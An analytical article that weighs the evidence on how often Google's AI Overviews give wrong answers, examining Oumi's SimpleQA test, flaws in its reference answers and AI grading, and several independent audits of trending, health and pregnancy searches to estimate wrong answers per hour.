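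Many of these faults do not involve a false answer in the ordinary sense. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A few had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

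With a sample of 1,000, the 3% could easily be 2% or 4%. It may also be too low, whatever the sample size, because the check finds a wrong reference answer only if the third trainer disagreed with it. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so if an article had the wrong date, all three trainers could have copied the error.

#### What Google changed

A year later, researchers at Google went through the questions again. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, criticised the original for incorrect reference answers, repetition and a lopsided choice of topics. It has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for instance. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, for these reasons:

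| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| Source website restricts use of its content by AI companies | 809 |
| Too many questions with the same type of answer or topic | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources gave conflicting answers | 145 |
| Too easy | 73 |

The researchers removed 3,326 questions, 145 of them because of doubts about the answer. They checked for such doubts only in the 1,218 questions left at that stage, and 12% of those failed. They also corrected some reference answers without removing the question, and do not say how many.

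Twelve percent is probably too high for SimpleQA as a whole. In the earlier steps, when Haas and colleagues had to choose which questions to keep, they favoured those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. If a question's reference answer is false, correct answers to it are marked wrong, so this selection would have concentrated the bad questions before the researchers looked for them.

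Not every removed question had a wrong reference answer, since conflicting sources were enough reason to remove one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores before and after these removals imply that, without using search, it had matched the reference answer on about a third of the 145 questions. At least some of those answers were presumably right.

#### How far could the error rate fall?

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the AI Overviews answered all of those questions correctly, the grader would have marked those correct answers wrong, and the real error rate would be 9 − 3 = 6%. Among Oumi's 1,609 questions, about 48 of the 137 answers marked wrong would then be correct.

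A false reference answer can also hide a mistake. If the trainers and the AI Overview both took a wrong date from Wikipedia, the grader would mark the AI Overview correct. If this happened on all the faulty questions, the real error rate would be 12%.

The truth is probably between these extremes. If the AI Overviews were right on half of the faulty questions, repeated the reference answer's mistake on a quarter, and gave some other wrong answer on the rest, the error rate would be 9 − 1.5 + 0.75, or about 8%. That uses OpenAI's figure of 3% for the share of questions that are faulty. With Google's figure of 12%, the same split would give 9 − 6 + 3 = 6%.

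The split is invented, but it is fairly safe to say that corrections to questions like the one about Lennon's car would only lower the error rate. If a question has two right answers and the answer key lists one, the only possible marking mistake is to count the other as wrong. "Full of errors" is an exaggeration for a set in which perhaps one question in thirty is faulty, but even that is a lot when the error rate is 9%.

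#### Oumi's reply

Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are within about three percentage points of each other on public leaderboards. If SimpleQA's reference answers were badly wrong, one would expect the models to do much better on SimpleQA Verified.

This argument fails because Google made two changes with opposite effects on scores. Removing doubtful questions and accepting numerical answers that were close raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. To keep the benchmark difficult, the researchers then removed questions that the leading models all got right, and the score fell to 55.6%, close to the model's 55.1% on the original SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues themselves note that the two changes cancel out.

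The scores also seem to be for models working without search, which is how Google designed SimpleQA Verified to be used, and a three-point gap matters much less for those models than for AI Overviews. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows half of the answers can lose only about 1.5 points to them, a small part of an error rate near 50%. An AI Overview that finds nearly every answer can lose almost three points, which is nearly a third of its 9% error rate.

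Webb also asks whether it is fair to criticize Oumi for not testing Google's product on a dataset Google made. It is reasonable to be wary of letting a company choose its own test, but Oumi did not need to run a new one. About a quarter of SimpleQA's questions are also in Google's set, so probably about 370 of the 1,609 answers Oumi marked were to those questions, and Oumi could have published their error rate separately. With so few answers, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points either way. Looking up the facts behind the 137 wrong answers, as the Times reporters did for the Bob Marley museum, would have been more informative.

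### One AI grading another

GPT-5 marked the answers, so any mistakes it made would distort the error rate and everything calculated from it, including the hourly estimate. Mistakes by HallOumi++, which checked the sources, would distort only the ungrounded share.

Marking an answer against a reference answer is one of the easier tasks for a language model, because it requires only comparing the two, such as 1987 with 1986, and no knowledge of the fact itself. It is harder to check whether several linked passages fully support a paragraph, which requires judging what each sentence implies and how much a reader can fairly infer.

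Google's own work shows how much harder longer answers are to grade. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four Google benchmarks for factual accuracy. One uses an AI grader to find false statements in long answers about pictures. Human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported. OpenAI's grader for SimpleQA, which has short answers, differed from human readers on two answers in 300.

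AI Overviews are longer than the answers SimpleQA's grader was built for, which could have made them harder for GPT-5 to grade. To find out what makes an answer hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the same answers graded ten times using OpenAI's instructions and read the ones whose marks varied most. Some were correct but included extra information, and others gave a number that was nearly right. OpenAI's instructions require a number to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, so a model that gave the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 103 km was marked wrong because the reference answer was 105 km. Google's revised instructions accept anything from 103 to 107 km.

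Answers that deny the information exists, like the one about Yo-Yo Ma's induction, also caused disagreement. One grader might treat them as false statements and another as failures to answer.

These problems would mostly make AI Overviews look slightly worse than they are. If GPT-5 erred as often as SimpleQA's original grader, correcting for its errors would change the estimate by about one point.

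The complaint is also an odd one for Google to make. Webb replied, correctly, that AI companies everywhere use AI graders, "including at Google". In Google's FACTS benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers to one set of questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers to another. For SimpleQA Verified, Google chose an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as the grader. Its grades put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5, so there is little sign here that an OpenAI grader grades Google's models harshly.

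The objection is stronger against the grounding figures, because the task is harder and Oumi's published hand check covered only 25 summaries. Yet one of Google's benchmarks, which tests whether a model's answer sticks to a document supplied with the question, shows a similar decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, a larger drop than the margins of error would explain. Between the same two models, accuracy on questions that required a web search rose from 63.9% to 83.8%. Oumi had likewise reported that AI Overviews gave more right answers but with weaker support for them. Google's test used different questions and graders, so it cannot confirm Oumi's percentages, but it makes the trend more believable.

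### Questions that people do not search for

Google told Ortiz that an artificial dataset like SimpleQA does not represent what people really ask. Few people have ever asked Google some of its questions, such as on what date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, or whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. A third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and a quarter are names of people.

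OpenAI also selected the questions for difficulty. Trainers could submit a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. For most of the set, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the older GPT-3.5, which let slightly easier questions through. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that this selection raises the failure rate, and adds that OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access.

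That second point weakens the first. The GPT models had to answer from memory, and a question that is hard to answer from memory can be easy to look up. Few people know who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but a search finds the name at once. According to Haas and colleagues, models that can use tools such as search perform nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. The researchers give no number, and their method partly favors this result, because they used models with search to decide which questions had conflicting answers. Even so, the result suggests that SimpleQA is much easier for a search engine than its origin implies.

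In other ways the questions are easier than ordinary searches. Each has one short answer that does not change, and two people found it independently on the web. SimpleQA has no questions like whether a rash is serious, which phone to buy or what time a shop closes today, where an answer can be unsafe, one-sided or out of date. A typical search may also be vague or misspelt, whereas OpenAI used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of the SimpleQA questions.

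Google is right that SimpleQA is unrepresentative, but this does not show that the 9% estimate is too high. SimpleQA's obscure topics raise the error rate, while its clear-cut questions lower it. Finding out which effect is larger would require tests with other kinds of questions.

Maarten Sap, the Carnegie Mellon researcher whom Ortiz interviewed, called the objection "somewhat valid" but considered outside tests crucial, because a company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest. Sap was particularly worried about wrong answers to health questions, but said they are hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. Only Google has that information, so anyone else who tests AI Overviews has to use substitute queries, which Google can call unrealistic.

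The test that Google proposed, SimpleQA Verified, would have addressed the complaint about wrong reference answers but not the one about unrealistic questions. It consists of questions from OpenAI's original test, selected again for difficulty, so it resembles everyday searching no better than the original. Haas and colleagues also recommend it only for measuring what a model knows without tools, whereas an AI Overview always has search results to work with.

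When Google has started from real user interests, it has also filtered for difficulty. For one FACTS benchmark, Cheng and colleagues collected questions that many users care about, such as "kevin abstract hometown". They chose the least common topics among them, then kept only questions that five freely available models had all failed. The score on such a set does not show how often ordinary users see a wrong answer, though the filtering is sensible for ranking models, since questions that every model can answer do not separate them.

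### The 28% error figure

The Times did not name the Google test in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, but the number matches Gemini 3 Pro's result on SimpleQA Verified. Google's announcement of the model, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, reports a score of 72.1% on that benchmark, which leaves 27.9%. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) repeats the score and explains that the benchmark tests a model's own knowledge, so the 28% describes a model that cannot search.

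The remainder also includes questions that the model did not answer, because accuracy on SimpleQA Verified is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. For Gemini models, the remainder is only slightly larger than the share of false answers, because they nearly always guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro left 1.1% of the questions unanswered, and Epoch AI found that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. If Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly, it gave a false answer to about 26% or 27% of the questions. The difference would be much larger for a more cautious model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined 64% of the questions when Epoch AI asked them without encouraging it to guess.

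The 28% error rate is for Gemini alone and Oumi's 9% is for AI Overviews, although the Times introduced the 28% as similar to Oumi's results. The difference supports Google's reply that AI Overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone. The two question sets are about equally hard for models without search, so the difference also gives a rough idea of how much the search engine helps.

The comparison is only rough, because the two tests may have used different models. The Decoder thought that Google's search engine was probably using a Flash version of Gemini 3, which is faster but less capable than Pro. In the previous generation, Pro answered 55% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly without search, and Flash answered 28%. If a Flash model wrote the AI Overviews, search helped even more than the comparison suggests.

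Even the stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, makes errors when it can search the web. In another FACTS benchmark, which allowed unlimited searches, it gave a false answer to about 12% of the questions. Those questions were much harder than SimpleQA's. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model first has to identify. Because the questions were harder and the search engine was Brave, not Google, the result does not estimate the error rate of AI Overviews. It does support Google's claim that its models lead in accuracy, because Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of the 15 models tested, ahead of GPT-5.

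### Has Google published an error rate of its own?

Google came closest to publishing an accuracy rate in May 2024, after the first wave of strange answers. It wrote in a blog post that in its tests, the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, an older search feature that shows key information from a web page with a link to it. The post gives no rate for either feature, so readers cannot tell whether "on par" means 99% or 85%. It also predates the Gemini 3 versions that Oumi tested, so it cannot describe their accuracy.

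The post gives one precise number, for violations of Google's content policies. Google found them on fewer than one in seven million different queries that produced an AI Overview. Those policies are about harmful or obscene material, so an AI Overview that gets the year of a museum's opening wrong does not violate them. The number is therefore compatible with almost any rate of wrong answers.

Google evidently had better data. According to the same post, it tested AI Overviews before the launch on samples of typical user queries and on a portion of real search traffic. Google accuses Oumi of failing to run this kind of test, but none of its replies to the Oumi study includes results from one. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. He thought that companies operating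 at this scale should pay for outside audits. Until Google releases its own results, it can show that Oumi's figure is uncertain, but not that the true figure is lower.

### Planted answers and unrealistic searches

Google gave a similar reply about manipulation. Adriance told the Times that the AI features use the same protections that keep the great majority of spam out of ordinary results, and that most examples like the hot-dog hoax relied on searches people wouldn't realistically make. Google had made a similar point in 2024 about "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that almost no one had asked before screenshots of the answer spread.

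This is plausible as a statement about frequency. Germain's hoax worked because no serious source ranks technology journalists by the number of hot dogs they can eat. Google's statement is less reassuring for someone who looks up a little-known company or a self-declared expert. Such searches are realistic, and few sources exist to contradict a false one. The hoax has no bearing on Oumi's error rate, because SimpleQA's questions are about facts that were documented by the end of 2023, and a prankster has little reason to plant false answers to them.

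### Did Google dispute the multiplication?

Neither the Times nor Ortiz reports any objection from Google to the calculation that turned the error rate into tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This is surprising because the calculation lacks a figure for coverage, which makes it the easiest part of the estimate to challenge.

Google may have had a reason not to correct the hourly estimate, because it would have had to say how many searches show an AI Overview and how often those summaries are wrong. Its complaint about unrealistic questions challenges the estimate indirectly, but it implies that the estimate could be too high or too low, whereas publishing the number of searches that show an AI Overview could only have reduced it.

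## What do tests with other kinds of questions find?

The share of wrong answers depends heavily on what people ask. In one 2026 test, AI Overviews were wrong about 10% to 15% of the time on facts that change over time, and they went wrong about half the time on questions with a false premise. Two larger studies, one of trending searches and one of health questions, mostly measured other things, such as whether the linked pages support a summary or whether it includes what a doctor would want to see. Their rates range from 3% to more than 60%, and none of them can replace Oumi's 9% estimate of wrong answers.

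### Facts that change and questions with a false premise

SimpleQA contains only questions whose answers stay the same. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment of Google's AI features for children, includes some questions whose answers change. Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, testers in the San Francisco Bay Area searched from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. When they asked for a known current fact, such as who holds an office or which version of a product is the latest, AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time. This result is the most comparable to Oumi's, because each question has one right answer and each AI Overview counts once.

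AI Overviews were fully accurate about 75% of the time on questions about news stories from a few days earlier. This standard is stricter than Oumi's because one wrong detail makes an answer fail. Wrong details were also the typical mistake. For example, when asked who was number one on the Billboard Artist 100, which ranks musicians, an AI Overview named the artist with the number one song.

The testers also asked about things that had not happened. For example, they asked what "final provisions" the Kids Online Safety Act contained when it was signed into law. The bill had not been signed, but the AI Overview listed its provisions anyway. AI Overviews rejected false premises only about half the time, compared with about 80% for AI Mode. When Stephen Punwasi searched for the date of Hulk Hogan's death, the AI Overview made the opposite mistake and rejected a true premise. The 50% figure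 cannot be worked into an overall error rate because it is unclear how many ordinary searches rest on a false premise.

These percentages come from few searches. The assessment's section on recent events used 280 prompts across AI Overviews, AI Mode and all the test accounts. If half went to AI Overviews and were divided equally among the three kinds of question, each percentage would be based on about 47 searches. The margin of error on the 85% to 90% figure would then be about ten points either way, too wide to distinguish that figure from Oumi's 91%.

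### Trending searches

Google's spokesperson told the Times that Oumi's test does not reflect what people search for. Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, used real searches. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected those that Google Trends, Google's public page on popular searches, listed as trending in the United States. A program in Northern Virginia then entered each one into Google, using a fresh browser with no search history.

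Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches, or 13.7%. The table shows how much this share varied. The row without sports is calculated from the other rows.

| Searches | Number | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Not questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| All except sports | 26,947 | 17.8% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
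| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
| Two words long | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Six or more words long | 3,608 | 58.1% |

A question here is any search that begins with one of 15 words, such as "who", "how" or "is". Coverage also varied by opening word, from 84% for "how" to 40% for "did".

Sports made up just over half the sample, partly because the American college basketball tournament took place in March. Shopping made up only 0.3%, though people shop on Google a billion times a day, which would be about 7% of all searches. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that trending searches may differ from the rest of Google's traffic, especially from rare searches and those unrelated to the news. The sample also contains many repeated searches, and counting each distinct search once raises the coverage to 16.0%.

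Only 36% of the AI Overviews in this sample responded to a question. The others responded to searches like "marion county", which have no reference answer. These AI Overviews can still contain false statements, but Oumi's method could not be used to mark them right or wrong.

#### What the linked pages supported

Xu and colleagues therefore checked individual claims. They used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of every page its AI Overview linked to.

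| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A linked page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| A linked page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% | The end time of the Oscars ceremony, which no page gave directly |
| The linked pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) |
| A linked page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a page says it only loops around it) |
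| No linked page addresses it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that lacked proper support. As in Oumi's test, an unsupported claim can still be true. For example, AXS might sell Coachella tickets even if none of the linked pages mentions it. Measuring the error rate would require checking whether the claims are true.

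The 11.0% could be too high. The program could not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so it counted claims from them as unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that linked to them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages linked for weather forecasts had often changed by the time the program read them, which is why only 48% of claims in the climate category had support. But that category accounts for just 128 of the 7,583 AI Overviews, so it adds less than a percentage point to the overall rate.

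The overall rate could also be too low. Two people re-marked 100 of the grader's verdicts, 20 from each row of the table. The grader made no mistakes on the three kinds of unsupported claim. It made one mistake in each group of 20 supported claims, both times by being too generous. If one in 20 of all the claims marked as supported lacked support, the overall rate would be between 15% and 16%. In a separate check of 100 summaries, the model had missed about one fact in six when splitting up the text, and nobody checked those facts against the pages.

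### From a rate per claim to a rate per answer

A rate of 11.0% looks low beside Oumi's finding that most AI Overviews were ungrounded, but Oumi counted AI Overviews and the 11.0% counts claims. If each claim has a chance p of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The AI Overviews on trending searches contained about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 13 were supported would be 0.89¹³, or about 22%, so about 78% of the answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The next table also applies this formula to shorter answers and to the 2.7% of claims that a linked page contradicted.

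| Claims in the answer | At least one unsupported (11% per claim) | At least one contradicted (2.7% per claim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% |
| 13 | 78% | 30% |

Xu and colleagues found full support for 3,141 of the 7,491 AI Overviews they could check, so the actual share with at least one unsupported claim was 58.1%. That is lower than 78% because unsupported claims are concentrated in some summaries. A summary on a topic with poor sources may have five, while many others have none. Summaries also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to have none.

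The study does not report how many AI Overviews contained a contradicted claim. There were 2,609 such claims, so at most 35% of summaries contained any. The share is probably below the 30% in the table, because some summaries would contain several.

The 2.7% does not mean that AI Overviews are more accurate than Oumi reported. Oumi's error rate ignores side facts, so a summary with the right year and two wrong side facts counts as correct. A count of individual claims would include both errors.

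A rate per claim also depends on how finely the researchers divide the text. Oumi's February sample had about three claims per AI Overview, compared with 13 for the trending searches. SimpleQA answers may be shorter, but Oumi's grader may also have combined facts that Grok would have counted as separate claims. If four facts each have an 11% chance of lacking support, a claim that combines them has a 37% chance of lacking full support. This could explain part of the gap between Oumi's 33% and the 11.0%.

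### Health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University tested health questions, the kind that most worried Maarten Sap. They took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released for testing AI models. They searched Google for them between 16 and 18 September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4%.

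That coverage is much higher than the 26.6% for trending health searches, probably because the questions are long. Half of them had more than 30 words, and many were conversations with several messages, each of which the researchers joined into one search. They repeated the main analyses on 1,714 single questions of at most 44 words and reached the same conclusions.

#### Physicians' criteria

Physicians had written criteria for each HealthBench question. There were typically about 12, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might earn seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. GPT-4.1 marked the AI Overviews against these criteria, and the overviews earned an average of 38.2% of the available points.

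AI Overviews lost points mainly for omissions, so the result does not mean that 62% of the answers were wrong. They scored 54.2% on the criteria for accuracy and 21.6% on those for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for something missing and 11% for something false. Physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer, so a short summary loses points for each caveat it omits.

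Two other results are closer to an error rate, but one is about three times the other. The criteria for 861 AI Overviews included a general check for factually incorrect information, and 6.6% failed it. For 2,065 AI Overviews, physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that the answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these, 22.2% made at least one such claim.

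The two groups of questions differ, but this does not explain the whole gap, because 28% of the AI Overviews that passed the general check made one of the specific claims. A grader evidently finds more errors when it is told what to look for. GPT-5 had this advantage in Oumi's test, but only for the one fact covered by the reference answer.

The 22.2%, or about 458 AI Overviews, applies to questions for which physicians expected a particular mistake, so it is probably higher than the rate for health questions in general. If none of the other AI Overviews that the researchers graded contained such a claim, the rate for all 3,474 would be 13%.

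Both numbers depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. In a check on 3,000 earlier chatbot answers, its marks matched physicians' marks slightly better than physicians' marks matched each other (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that check covered only general criteria shared by many questions, not the specific criteria behind the 22.2%, and the researchers lacked the clinical training to check GPT-4.1's marks on those themselves.

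#### How HallOumi performed in a hand check

Agnoli and colleagues also used the public version of HallOumi to compare the summaries with their sources. Of the 12,175 statements that had a citation and could be scored, HallOumi classified 47.1% as supported. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

Two people then judged 100 of the statements by hand. They agreed with HallOumi on 81, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements they found support where HallOumi had found none. HallOumi had recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (90.9%). The researchers corrected for these mistakes with the same formula that Lee and colleagues give for AI graders:

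(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567.

The estimate of 56.7% has a wide confidence interval, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because it depends on only 100 hand-checked statements.

The hand check also casts doubt on Oumi's grounding figures. Agnoli and colleagues write that Oumi used the same model, but Webb names HallOumi++, which may be more accurate. If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, correcting for them would raise the share of supported claims in Oumi's February sample from 67% to 86%. That would leave 14% unsupported, close to the 11.0% for trending searches.

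Even after the correction, support was much lower for the health questions than for the trending ones. This is partly because the Northwestern researchers accepted only the pages cited for a particular statement, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted any page linked anywhere in the summary. If an AI Overview attached a statement's source to the wrong sentence, the statement would count as supported only under the second method. The health questions were also more complicated, and support fell from 52% for those with the fewest criteria to 46% for those with the most.

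#### Baby care and pregnancy

In an earlier health audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched Google for 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy on 8 and 9 April 2025. They took the questions from real Bing searches and reworded some. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of them. For 322 questions it also showed a featured snippet, and three people, rather than an AI grader, compared the two answers.

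The answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of these pairs. They were direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe, in only 1.8% of all pairs, and they gave different numbers in 18.7%. In the other 11.8%, they differed in some other way, such as how serious they made a risk sound. Questions beginning with "when" were the worst, with different numbers in 57% of pairs.

The audit did not establish which answer was right. Some of the mismatched numbers probably don't mean that either answer was wrong, since two reputable sources can give different ranges for how long baby acne lasts. If every pair of opposite answers or mismatched numbers did contain a wrong answer, the error rates of the two features would add up to at least 20.5%, so at least one of them would exceed 10%. The result is also compatible with Google's 2024 statement that the two features are equally accurate, since they could be wrong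 equally often on different questions.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated and then hidden. Of those that could be compared with a snippet, 31% were consistent with it, against 67% of the visible ones. Google therefore seems to filter out some of its worst summaries, so if it showed summaries for more searches, a larger share of them might be wrong.

Only 11% of the visible AI Overviews advised readers to consult a medical professional. This measures caution rather than accuracy. A correct answer about when babies start teething, for example, may not need such advice.

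### Contested topics and changes in wording

Some misleading summaries are hard to mark as right or wrong. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents an account by three Australian researchers, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, of searches they ran on two conspiracy theories for a week in January 2026. One is that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme. The other is that "15-minute cities", an idea for putting shops and services within easy reach of homes, are a plan to control residents.

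AI Overviews generally rejected both theories, though often only by calling them misinformation. However, 12.5% of the summaries on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Searches that used the believers' own words, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced noticeably different summaries from neutral searches. Google replied that AI Overviews are meant to match web content to the words in a query and that the vast majority are accurate. The study covers only two theories. Its results also don't translate directly into a count of wrong answers, because a summary can give a false claim too much credit without containing a false sentence.

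Wording can matter on ordinary topics too. Grossman and colleagues found that small edits to a query changed the results of AI search more than those of traditional search. Hu and colleagues tested whether answers leaned towards the wording of the question by asking if it was "safe" or "unsafe" for infants to have juice, and found no evidence that they did.

When Common Sense Media repeated the same history questions, the answers to 43% of the repeats differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. Oumi asked each SimpleQA question in one wording, but people looking for the same fact may word the question differently and get a different answer.

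### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table puts the main results next to Oumi's. Each percentage is the share that failed.

| Source | Searches | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | SimpleQA questions | Answer disagrees with the reference answer | AI Overviews | 8.5% |
| Common Sense Media | Current facts | Answer is wrong or out of date | AI Overviews | 10–15% |
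| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | A linked page contradicts the claim | Claims | 2.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim lacks proper support | Claims | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Cited page does not support the statement | Cited statements | 43% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Answer contains a harmful or inaccurate claim that physicians had named | AI Overviews with such a criterion | 22.2% |
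| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Answer misses points | Available points | 61.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Baby care and pregnancy | Answer is inconsistent with the featured snippet | Pairs of answers | 32.3% |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, because the same AI Overview can pass one test and fail another. Suppose someone asks whether to take antibiotics for a cold. The AI Overview correctly answers that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, but it links to a page that does not mention this and leaves out the symptoms that should prompt a visit to a doctor. This answer would not add to Oumi's error rate, but it would add to Oumi's share of ungrounded answers, and it would earn only part of the points on a physician's rubric.

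Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between a summary's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI Overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%). This may be because Gemini answers largely from its training and adds links afterwards, though the study could not establish this. For the short questions the correlation was 0.06, which is still far too weak for the links in a health answer to predict whether it is right.

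## How many wrong answers an hour does the evidence support?

For early 2026, the evidence supports roughly 5 to 26 million wrong AI Overviews an hour. The lower figure applies if 14% of searches show an AI Overview and 6% of those are wrong, and the higher one if 50% show one and 9% of those are wrong. The Times's "tens of millions" fits the upper part of this range. Counting every search as if it showed an AI Overview gives 51 million, about twice the top of the range. All these figures depend on Oumi's error rate holding for other kinds of searches.

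### The estimate for different inputs

With Google's five trillion searches, Oumi's 9% and the 13.7% coverage that Xu and colleagues measured on trending searches, the hourly estimate (searches a year × coverage × error rate ÷ 8,760) comes to

5,000,000,000,000 × 0.137 × 0.09 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour.

The table gives the results for other combinations, in millions an hour.

| Coverage | AI Overviews shown | Wrong at 3% | Wrong at 6% | Wrong at 9% | Wrong at 15% |
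|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 80 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 114 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| 50% | 285 | 8.6 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 42.8 |
| 100% | 571 | 17.1 | 34.2 | 51.4 | 85.6 |

The 9% rate is Oumi's February result, which would fall to 6% if faulty reference answers explained a third of the errors. Oumi's October round gave 15%, which is also the top of Common Sense Media's range for facts that change. The 3% column covers the possibility that ordinary searches are much easier than SimpleQA, though no test of whole answers has produced a rate that low.

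For AI Overviews to give "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour, or at least 10 million, they would have to appear in about 20% of searches if 9% of them are wrong, 29% if 6% are wrong, and 58% if 3% are wrong.

### How many searches show an AI Overview?

Google does not publish the share of searches that show an AI Overview. The best outside measurement for ordinary users comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation that does not sell a search product. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 these people visited Google results pages 91,121 times and made 68,879 different searches. The researchers ran each search again in April and got an AI Overview for 12,593 of them, or 18%.

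Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, breaks the figure down by search length and wording. AI Overviews appeared for 8% of one- and two-word searches, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a question word. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern a year later.

At 18% coverage and a 9% error rate, Google would show about 9 million wrong answers an hour. But the panel's searches took place 11 months before Oumi's February round, and coverage has probably grown since.

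Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell search-marketing software or traffic data. They track keywords, which are search phrases businesses might want to appear for, and record which ones bring up an AI Overview. These companies gain customers when businesses worry about AI Overviews, and some of their reports also advertise their products. Semrush's report (2025) ends with a guide to monitoring AI Overviews with its own tools.

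Semrush tracked more than 10 million keywords and found that the share with an AI Overview rose from 6.5% in January 2025 to 24.6% in July, then fell to 15.7% in November. Ahrefs, a competitor, found AI Overviews on 20.5% of 146 million results pages in a study published that November, according to Brandon Himpfen's summary, *Google AI Overviews Appear on 21% of Desktop Search Queries*. BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* reports far higher shares, 45% for November and 48% for February 2026, the month of Oumi's second round. BrightEdge does not disclose how many keywords it tracks.

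By July 2026, the figures from two of the trackers had moved close to BrightEdge's. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported 43% from Similarweb, which sells web traffic data, and 48% from Semrush.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth is real. Semrush's share tripled in eight months, which could reflect a large expansion by Google, a change in the keywords Semrush tracks, or both. Similarweb's figures for past growth are inconsistent. Search Engine Roundtable describes a Similarweb chart that climbs from about 15% to 43% "in a short period of time", while Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* puts the share of American searches with an AI Overview at more than 40%, up from "roughly a third" a year earlier.

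In December 2025, Grossman and other academic researchers entered 5,000 queries from ORCAS, a public collection of real users' searches, and got an AI Overview for 51.5% of them. They consider this their most representative figure, and it is close to the 50% that Chandler assumed.

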